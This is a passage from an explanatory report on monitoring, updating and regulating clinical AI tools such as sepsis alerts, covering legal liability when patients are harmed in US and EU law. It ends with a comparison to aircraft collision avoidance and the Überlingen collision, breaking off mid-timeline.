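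Hospitals can detect problems fastest in the data going into the software and the number of alerts coming out. If a laboratory's lactate results stop reaching the software on Tuesday, an hourly count of results will show it the same day. Changes in accuracy take far longer to detect. Suppose a hospital treats 60 patients with sepsis a month, and the model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%. The monthly figure can vary by about 12 points either way through chance alone, so one low month is weak evidence of a decline. The hospital would need about 190 patients, or just over three months of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A hospital with 20 such patients a month would need more than nine months.

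A monitoring system can also cause alert fatigue. If a hospital tracks 20 measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given week, it will get one false alarm a week on average.

### When an alert prevents what it predicted

When a tool works, monitoring can make it look less accurate, because treatment prevents some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients for risk of septic shock and flags 100 of them. If the alerts are hidden from staff, 50 patients go into shock, including 40 of those flagged. If staff can see the alerts, early treatment prevents half of those 40 cases, so the share of flagged patients who go into shock falls from 40% to 20%.

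| | Alerts hidden | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is the same and 20 patients have avoided shock, but it looks worse on both measures. Someone reading these figures might switch it off. If the maker retrains it on the new records instead, the next version may learn that patients like these are fairly safe, and stop flagging them.

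Alerts can also distort the figures in the other direction. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing because of dehydration, and an alert prompts the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. The patient now meets the study's definition of sepsis, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. Both distortions can occur in the same hospital, which makes it hard to know whether the model's measured performance is too high or too low.

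Wong and colleagues were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis was about equally common before and after the new model arrived. The hospitals had also been using the older model's alerts, so the switch probably changed doctors' habits less than a first alert would have. The researchers would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The researchers say the problem has no standard solution.

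One partial remedy is to keep hiding the alert for a small, random share of patients, who still get ordinary care. Their outcomes show how accurate the model is when nobody responds to its alerts. This is feasible, since the trial of Epic's first model randomly silenced about half of its alerts, but a hospital that believes an alert saves lives may be unwilling to do it permanently. Such a hospital could hide alerts only for patients whose scores are barely above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful.

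Doctors can also review charts afterward, which works well for flagged patients but poorly for unflagged patients picked at random. In Dutta and colleagues' trial, only about five of every 789 unflagged visits involved sepsis, so a reviewer would read around 150 charts to find one missed case. It makes more sense to start with unflagged patients who later went to intensive care.

### A rule for switching the tool off

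Someone has to decide when a figure is bad enough to act on. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests that hospitals agree before launch on the criteria for acting, including a rise in false positives, important missed cases, unacceptable differences between patient groups and large changes in data quality. It also recommends putting a named clinician in charge of the tool.

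A hospital might decide that the sepsis alert stops automatically if no lactate results arrive for six hours, that a doctor investigates if weekly alerts rise by half, and that the tool goes back to running silently if its sensitivity over three months is below 45%. Setting these limits early matters more than the exact numbers, because once a hospital has paid for a system and trained hundreds of people to use it, it can always find a reason to wait for another month of data.

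*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that a system may remain accurate on average while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients. A rule that suspends the tool only when its average accuracy falls would then leave it in use for the patients affected.

Switching the tool off is safe only if staff can manage without it. They need another way to screen for sepsis and enough recent practice to use it, so the evidence about lost skills matters here too. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes training clinicians on past cases in which a model's performance got worse, with the Epic model's alerts as an example. This could help them recognise a failing tool before the problem shows up in the quarterly figures.

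### Updating a model within agreed limits

Correcting a model creates a new version, and the evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one. In the United States, a maker that significantly changes a cleared device usually needs the FDA to review it again. This discourages frequent updates, even when the old version's performance is declining.

Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, though a change outside the plan may still need one. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

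A plan for a sepsis model might let the maker retrain it once a year on recent patients, using the same inputs. The new version would have to match the old one's sensitivity in every age group and raise at most 5% more alerts on a fixed set of test cases. If it failed, the maker would have to keep the old version. The plan would not let the maker extend the model to children or have it start ordering antibiotics.

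These plans are a sensible compromise, because regulators review the method of updating once instead of every update. But they depend on good tests. If a maker tries twenty versions on the same test cases and releases the one with the best score, that version may have done well partly by luck. Test cases also become outdated. The model that Michigan had to switch off might have passed a test that used cases from before the pandemic.

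An update can also make a hospital's existing threshold unsuitable. Suppose the new version ranks patients better but gives everyone somewhat higher scores. A hospital that keeps its threshold at 9 could see its alerts double. Hospitals also adjust the second Epic model to their own patients, so each may be running a slightly different model. All four systems in Wong and colleagues' study had adjusted it, so the researchers couldn't say how well the unadjusted model works.

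For these reasons, a hospital should test updates as well as the original product. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends approving each update against criteria set beforehand and keeping the ability to return to the previous version. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that the hospital should keep its own record of which version it is running rather than rely on the vendor's.

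### What hospitals do in practice

AI has spread faster than this kind of testing. *Clinical Domain* reports that three-quarters of US health systems had at least one AI application by 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their electronic records. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have made these checks, so patients at poorer hospitals may be getting the least tested software.

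Federal figures for 2024 are better: about four in five hospitals that used predictive AI reported some evaluation of its accuracy. But the figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from a silent trial to a few hours of work in a spreadsheet.

Evidence about what happens after launch is thinner. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool afterwards. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which is too strong, because a study may not mention a monitoring committee that exists. Yesil also does not identify the review, so readers can't easily check how it chose the 12 studies. The review's findings are a reason for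 concern, but not a good measure of how common the problem is.

Other reviews give a similar impression. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found little direct evidence on monitoring in live use, most of it from radiology and from rich countries. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on how to monitor these systems. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use. A hospital that wants to monitor its sepsis model properly therefore has to work out much of the method itself.

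Accreditation could press hospitals to do more. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. The guidance recommends ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety problems, but it is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation.

CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025) is for teams that develop and install AI to fill in and summarise for executives. One of its stated purposes is to find out how well it works in real organisations, so completing it is not yet good evidence that a tool is safe. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) asks clinicians to learn how their tools operate and to follow their organisation's rules on oversight. It notes that smaller organisations may have to create those rules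 first.

Testing and monitoring are hardest for small hospitals, which have fewer specialists and take longer to collect enough cases. They could probably save money by pooling their results, or by having the system's maker do the analysis for every hospital and an outside group check it.

### Reported injuries and proven causes

Reports of injuries can also reveal problems that testing missed. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, and others can report them voluntarily. The reports can provide early warning of a danger, but they don't establish what caused it.

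The TruDi Navigation System shows the difficulty. It guides surgeons during sinus operations, close to the brain and major arteries. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it.

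According to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), at least ten people had reportedly been injured by November 2025, with injuries including leaks of the fluid around the brain, punctured skulls, and strokes after damage to major arteries. Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas and say the AI caused their injuries. Modern Diplomacy attributes the injuries mainly to incorrect information from the system, but notes that the FDA does not determine what caused the events in its reports. According to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to any injury and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the injuries happened.

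Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate. But if surgeons used the system in nine times as many operations after 2021, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Publicity and lawsuits can also lead people to report events they would once have ignored, and sinus surgery sometimes injures patients even without a navigation system. An investigator would want to know the number of operations each year and, for each injury, where the screen showed the instrument and where it actually was.

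Totals for all AI devices are even harder to interpret. Reuters counted at least 1,401 FDA reports involving devices on the agency's list of 1,357 AI products, according to Ground News. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software or algorithms. A report about an AI-equipped scanner may concern a broken cable, and a report that doesn't mention software may still describe a software error that nobody recognised.

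That is especially likely when a warning never appears. A surgeon who punctures a skull knows immediately that something has gone wrong, and may suspect the navigation system. When a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, staff see only that the patient got worse, which is common in sepsis. AHRQ suggests that hospitals add AI to the categories in their own incident reports and train risk managers to recognise when it may have contributed to harm. Hospitals will also need to save what the software displayed at the time, because a score that updates every 15 minutes may have changed a lot by the time anyone investigates.

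## Who is legally liable when a patient is harmed

An injured patient, or the family of a patient who has died, can sue the clinician, the hospital or the company that made the software, and each claim requires different proof. Whoever sues has to prove what went wrong, so a record of what the software displayed can matter as much in court as in a hospital's own investigation.

In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello describes a fictional sepsis tool called VitalSign. It checks 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the predicted risk of sepsis is 25% or higher. Before the hospital had it, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift by observation and with a simpler calculator. Suppose a patient at this hospital develops sepsis, his predicted risk never reaches 25%, nobody treats him until he is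 in shock, and he dies.

### What the family would have to prove

The family would claim negligence against the nurse or doctor. They must show that the clinician owed the man a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused his death. The standard is what a reasonably competent professional would do in the circumstances, including the time available, and expert witnesses usually tell the court what that is. A competent nurse with eight patients might reasonably rely on the tool for an hour, but not if she can see the man growing confused.

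An opaque model makes this claim harder to prove. If VitalSign works well for most patients but badly for those on dialysis, the family has to show that the nurse should have known this. Mello and Guha (2024) point out in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that such differences between groups of patients make it hard to prove a physician should have distrusted a particular output.

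Proving the cause can be harder still. American courts generally ask whether the mistake more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients like this man die with prompt treatment and 30 die with late treatment. The delay then accounts for only 10 of the 30 deaths, so the family loses even if everyone agrees that the delay was careless. The family could win only if the delay had more than doubled the risk of death. Some states instead compensate patients for a lost chance of survival. A family that blames a missing alert must also show that somebody would have acted on it in time, which is far from certain because clinicians were slow to answer many of TREWS's alerts.

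The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself. Here the family would ask why it stopped the screening at the start of each shift, and whether it ever tested VitalSign on its own patients. The court would compare its conduct with that of other careful hospitals. As more hospitals test their models locally, a hospital that doesn't will find it harder to defend not having done so.

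The family can often prove this kind of carelessness without explaining how the model works. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, one of the cases Mello and Guha discuss, the patient's side accused the hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. The hospital in the VitalSign case might reply that the nurse should have noticed the sepsis anyway, but that defence is weak if the hospital employs the nurse. The defence is stronger when a doctor made the mistake, because many American doctors are independent contractors.

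The family's claim against the maker would be that the product was defective. In most US states, they must show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design was available. This is easier to show for a saw, where an engineer can present a better guard, than for a neural network. Mello and Guha, quoted by JD Supra, write that patients can suggest better training data or validation but may struggle to prove their case. They might have to build the alternative model and show that it would have flagged this man. Courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object.

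Patients fare better in court when the software's fault is visible. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a confusing screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not, and the court let the claim against the software company proceed. An expert can identify a badly designed menu much more easily than a bad weight in a neural network.

Makers of some devices have a further defence called preemption, in which federal approval blocks certain state-law claims. The US Supreme Court accepted this defence in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) for devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process. It had earlier mostly rejected the defence for devices cleared by premarket notification. Most AI devices take that route, so preemption will probably protect fewer of their makers.

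### When the maker can point to the doctor

A doctor's decision often comes between the software and the injury, so the software's maker can argue that the decision caused the harm. In claims that a maker failed to warn of a risk, American law gives makers a stronger version of this argument, the learned intermediary doctrine.

Courts developed the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs. A drug company normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, about a drug's risks, because the doctor knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. If the company warned the doctor adequately, the patient can't win a lawsuit against it by showing that nobody warned the patient directly. Courts have extended the doctrine to many medical devices, and makers of decision support tools can argue that it should cover them too.

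Suppose VitalSign's maker had told the hospital that the tool often misses sepsis in dialysis patients. The maker could argue that it had warned the right people. The family would have to show that the warning was inadequate, perhaps because it was on page 60 of a manual that no clinician received. They could also claim that the design was defective, since the doctrine generally doesn't protect makers from design claims.

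The reasoning behind the doctrine is sound when a doctor can read about a drug's side effects in advance and weigh them for each patient, but much weaker when a doctor has two minutes to respond to a score and can't tell whether the warning applies. When software acts alone, there is no intermediary, so a maker such as Doctronic has good reason to insure itself.

Licences can also shift the risk by leaving all final decisions to clinicians, disclaiming the accuracy of the output or requiring the hospital to cover the maker's losses. The patient never signed the licence, so its terms don't automatically defeat the patient's claim. A court may still use them to decide what the maker had undertaken to do, as the Supreme Court of Alabama did in a case about heart screening.

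### The Alabama heart-screening case

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors owned the clinic, Isaac Health, which used a screening programme licensed from the company HeartWise. These facts come from the court's May 2023 opinion (SC-2022-0847), which Justia reproduces as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

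The clinic's staff gave each patient up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. Employees there entered them into software that marked each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to fixed protocols. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. According to one of the clinic's doctors, HeartWise never received the ultrasound images of Sampson's heart, and nobody interpreted them before he died.

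The report described his ultrasound measurements as normal. In September a nurse practitioner reviewed it with him and, his mother testified, gave him a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later he collapsed and died. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

His widow, Alicia, sued for wrongful death. She accused the clinic, its doctors and HeartWise of negligence, and the clinic and HeartWise of fraud. The trial judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and she appealed.

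| Allegation | Result of the appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked the judge to rule on it |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | Several reasons, including the licence and a lack of evidence |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | Sampson may have relied on its website when choosing the clinic |
| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | No evidence that its sign and brochures changed his decision |

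Bettelheim says the developer escaped liability because of the licence. The licence did matter, because the court used it to decide who was responsible for what. HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the measurements correctly and return the report, while the doctors had to interpret the report and make a diagnosis.

But the court gave other reasons too. Alicia Sampson had accused HeartWise of misreading the heart tests and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, which were the doctors' jobs. Neither she nor her experts claimed that HeartWise had entered the data wrongly, used inaccurate protocols or designed the programme carelessly. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it, but said he was not criticising HeartWise. Finally, her allegations concerned medical care, which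 is covered by an Alabama statute that both sides agreed did not apply to HeartWise.

The decision therefore protects developers less than it appears to. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it counted accurate protocols among HeartWise's responsibilities. A patient who could prove that a sepsis model miscalculated would have a much stronger case than Alicia Sampson did. The main opinion does not mention the learned intermediary doctrine, and it binds only Alabama's courts.

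The court also did not find the doctors negligent. It revived the claim against them only because the trial judge had ruled on an issue no one had raised. Mello and Guha instead attribute the revival to the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the report or reached the right answer themselves. The court left open how much checking the law requires of a doctor when software reports that everything is normal.

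The revived fraud claim may be the more useful precedent for patients. HeartWise could say that it never practised medicine, but it had advertised its programme to the public. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or contributed to the death, because the defendants had not raised those points in time. A company that advertises very high accuracy on its website may still struggle to avoid liability by pointing to a licence that guarantees almost nothing.

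Courts may be growing more willing to hold AI companies responsible. Martin Hilbert told Axios that this is happening around the country, although the only medical case in Bettelheim's article is the Alabama one. In a clearer example from outside medicine, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed against the maker of a chatbot that a 14-year-old boy had used before his suicide (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The Texas lawsuits over the TruDi surgical system could test similar claims in medicine.

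### Why a human reviewer can raise a hospital's exposure

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside health care. They found that patients struggle when they can't identify a specific design flaw, because they must show how and why the software made an error as well as that it made one. Courts also don't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so judges might apply the Alabama ruling, which concerned fixed protocols, to a model that learned from data.

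Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports Mello's conclusion that a poor model that nobody can explain may lead to fewer successful lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers can't prove that the opaque model caused the harm. Tools that keep a person involved may also expose hospitals and clinicians to more liability, because a patient can connect the error to what that person did.

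This gives hospitals a bad incentive, because adding a reviewer may both make patients safer and give them someone to sue. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a clinic that reduces its doctors to checking an AI's output, then gives them more patients because checking is quick. The paper warns that such doctors become "liability sponges", much like the operators Elish describes as moral crumple zones.

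Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge each tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they would do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The first three are essentially *p*, *c* and *H* in the inequality for when a check is worth its delay. Like the FDA's grid, the list leaves out the harm from delay, although a patient can sue over that too. But Mello and Guha recognise that courts might eventually fault hospitals for failing to adopt a useful tool.

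They also think hospitals have a strong bargaining position because many companies want their business and their data. A hospital can ask how the developer validated the model and how to audit it, and can require the developer to carry insurance. They suggest that developers pay for errors in the output and hospitals pay for misuse or poor installation. This division is sensible, but the two sides could still dispute who pays when a badly chosen threshold causes a patient with a middling score to go undiagnosed. A small hospital may also have much less bargaining power than a large academic one.

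Mello also advises hospitals to consider disclosing their use of AI to patients. A patient who learns about it only after an injury may add a claim that they never gave informed consent. In an emergency there may be no time to discuss this, so a general notice in advance may be the best a hospital can do.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and the terms depend partly on what the lawyers think a jury would do. Researchers have studied how jurors might decide by asking members of the public to judge invented cases.

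Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

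Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts decide these cases without juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher scores mean a more reasonable decision and a lower risk of liability.

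| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest scores to doctors who rejected the AI's standard advice, departing from both the AI and normal practice. Doctors got little or no credit for rejecting unusual advice and giving the normal dose. Lawyers had feared that the law would punish doctors for following AI advice that departed from standard care, but these results suggest that the fear was exaggerated.

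The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, though differences between the samples could also explain the drop. Tacconelli and colleagues call accepting and rejecting unusual advice statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. That margin is larger than the 0.71-point penalty they treat as meaningful, so "equivalent" is too strong.

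Radiology studies are closer to urgent care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one version, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed. The figure was nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

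A radiologist who wrongly agrees with an all-clear from the software is in no more legal danger than one who works without it, but one who overrules a correct warning is in more danger. This could reinforce the errors of omission seen among breast screening readers. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists also have an incentive to agree with doubtful warnings, which leads to needless tests for patients.

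Telling mock jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologists. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third if participants knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. A hospital that has measured its tool's performance locally would have better figures to show a jury than those in the manufacturer's brochure.

The follow-up study *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* varied how the radiologist used the AI. Its 282 participants read about an emergency patient with possible bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist disagreed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with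 the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, although the counts give 41%. Either difference is large, given that the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suggested in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading images twice might also help safeguard doctors' judgement.

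That second benefit is uncertain, because answering first made the veterinary radiologists less likely to accept advice, whether it was good or bad. Requiring two readings might therefore reduce a hospital's legal risk without making its diagnoses more accurate, and in a suspected stroke the extra reading could delay treatment.

All of these participants read short descriptions. They didn't hear from opposing lawyers or expert witnesses, or deliberate with other jurors. The results are therefore better evidence of which side people sympathize with than of how often doctors would lose real cases. They do support the American Medical Association's worry that doctors can be blamed however they respond to a tool.

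### The European Union's new product liability rules

European law is about to make claims against makers easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to a sepsis tool sold before then. A substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring an older tool under the new rules.

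The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers injuries to people but not purely financial losses. Two sets of rules help patients prove their case.

The first concerns disclosure. A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results for similar patients. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

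The directive also tells courts to presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity.

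A family could use the broader rule if a tool missed most dialysis patients in the maker's own tests and then missed their father, who was on dialysis. They wouldn't have to explain how the neural network works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the laboratory never sent his results. In most member states, it can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

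The directive would also weaken two arguments that help makers in the United States. A maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, and that liability doesn't shrink if a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm, although the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. Alicia Sampson might still have lost under these rules, since a programme designed for people in their fifties isn't necessarily defective because a clinic used it on someone aged 29.

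A hospital that changes the software it buys may take on the manufacturer's liability. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. This could apply to a hospital that retrains a sepsis model without the maker's involvement, but probably not to one that only adjusts the threshold within the range the maker allows.

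Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The deadline matters because a patient normally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

The new rules do not help a patient prove that a hospital or doctor used AI carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier, through rules on disclosure and a presumption that certain failures had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the maker of a sepsis model than a hospital that ignored the maker's warnings about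 how to use it.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over reviving the withdrawn rules. A Green member rejected the idea that liability holds back new technology, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved.

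### Reconstructing an urgent decision

Whatever the legal rules, a court has to establish what data the software had, what it displayed and how people responded. Mello advises hospitals to document which model version and software package they use. For an urgent decision, a hospital also needs a record of the inputs the software received, the output and threshold, when the output appeared on someone's screen, and how that person responded.

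The following invented log shows why the times need to be separate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | Nurse draws blood |
| 02:44 | Lactate result reaches the software |
| 02:45 | Model version 2.3 gives a score of 31, above the threshold of 20 |
| 03:25 | Nurse opens the chart and the alert appears |
| 03:26 | Nurse records that a doctor will hear about it immediately |
| 04:15 | Doctor orders antibiotics |

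If the hospital kept only the times of the blood sample, the score and the antibiotic order, staff might seem to have ignored a high score for two hours. The full log shows that they had a warning for 50 minutes. Another 40 minutes passed because the maker or the hospital had chosen to show the alert only when someone opened the chart. After 03:26, the nurse may have called a doctor who was resuscitating someone else, or may never have called, so the hospital should also save the time of any call.

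Software can record nearly all of this automatically, without delaying treatment. A clinician's reasons are harder to capture. One or two taps, such as "infection unlikely" or "already treating", may be all that is practical during an emergency. A longer note written afterwards should have its own timestamp so that nobody mistakes it for what the clinician thought at the time of the decision.

The records will not always help the clinician. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. If a radiologist dismissed a mark beside what proved to be a tumour, the saved mark would be strong evidence for the patient, and jurors might forget how many false marks the radiologist had correctly dismissed that day. A hospital should therefore be able to produce the tool's overall error rates along with the image. The same paper cites a European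 survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility for an AI's mistakes, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

A hospital also has to keep its records long enough to have them when a patient or family sues. Under the EU's AI Act, hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. But Alicia Sampson sued almost two years after her husband died, and the EU's new product liability directive gives patients three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could comply with the AI Act and still have no way to show what its staff saw.

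## How aviation and power grids divide decisions between people and machines

Airlines and power companies have tried to settle in advance whether a person or a machine decides in an emergency, because there may be only seconds to act. Both have succeeded for a few narrow decisions, often after a disaster showed that the old rules were unclear.

### How two aircraft avoid each other

Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners apart. If that fails, the last protection is an onboard collision avoidance system, usually TCAS II. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their identity and altitude. The system uses the replies to work out how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching, then projects both flight paths forward.

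*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the times at which a collision-avoidance system warns pilots above 20,000 feet. About 48 seconds before the closest approach, the system announces "traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but don't manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", which the pilots should begin to follow within five seconds.

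*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how a collision avoidance system chooses its instruction in two steps. The system first calculates the vertical gap that a standard climb and a standard descent would each leave, and picks the direction with the larger gap. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room, 400 feet in the paper's example.

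Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so their collision avoidance systems coordinate. The first system to choose a direction sends the other a message ruling out that direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its instruction, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation. The tie-break is arbitrary, but it hardly matters which aircraft gets which instruction as long as the two differ.

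When the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issues an instruction, the crew has no time to check it with a controller. The usual instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If it comes 35 seconds before the closest approach, a crew that responds after five seconds will have moved about 750 feet by then, ignoring the time it takes to reach that speed. A crew that spends 20 seconds checking will have moved only 375 feet. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews obey.

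### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo jet with a crew of two were both flying at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and phoned three times but couldn't get through.

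| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both aircraft's systems announce "traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The systems tell the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend; the cargo jet's crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 19 | He tells its crew that the other aircraft is to their right, when it is to their left |
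| 13 | The cargo jet's crew reports its descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 5 | The Tupolev's copilot says again that the system is telling them to climb |

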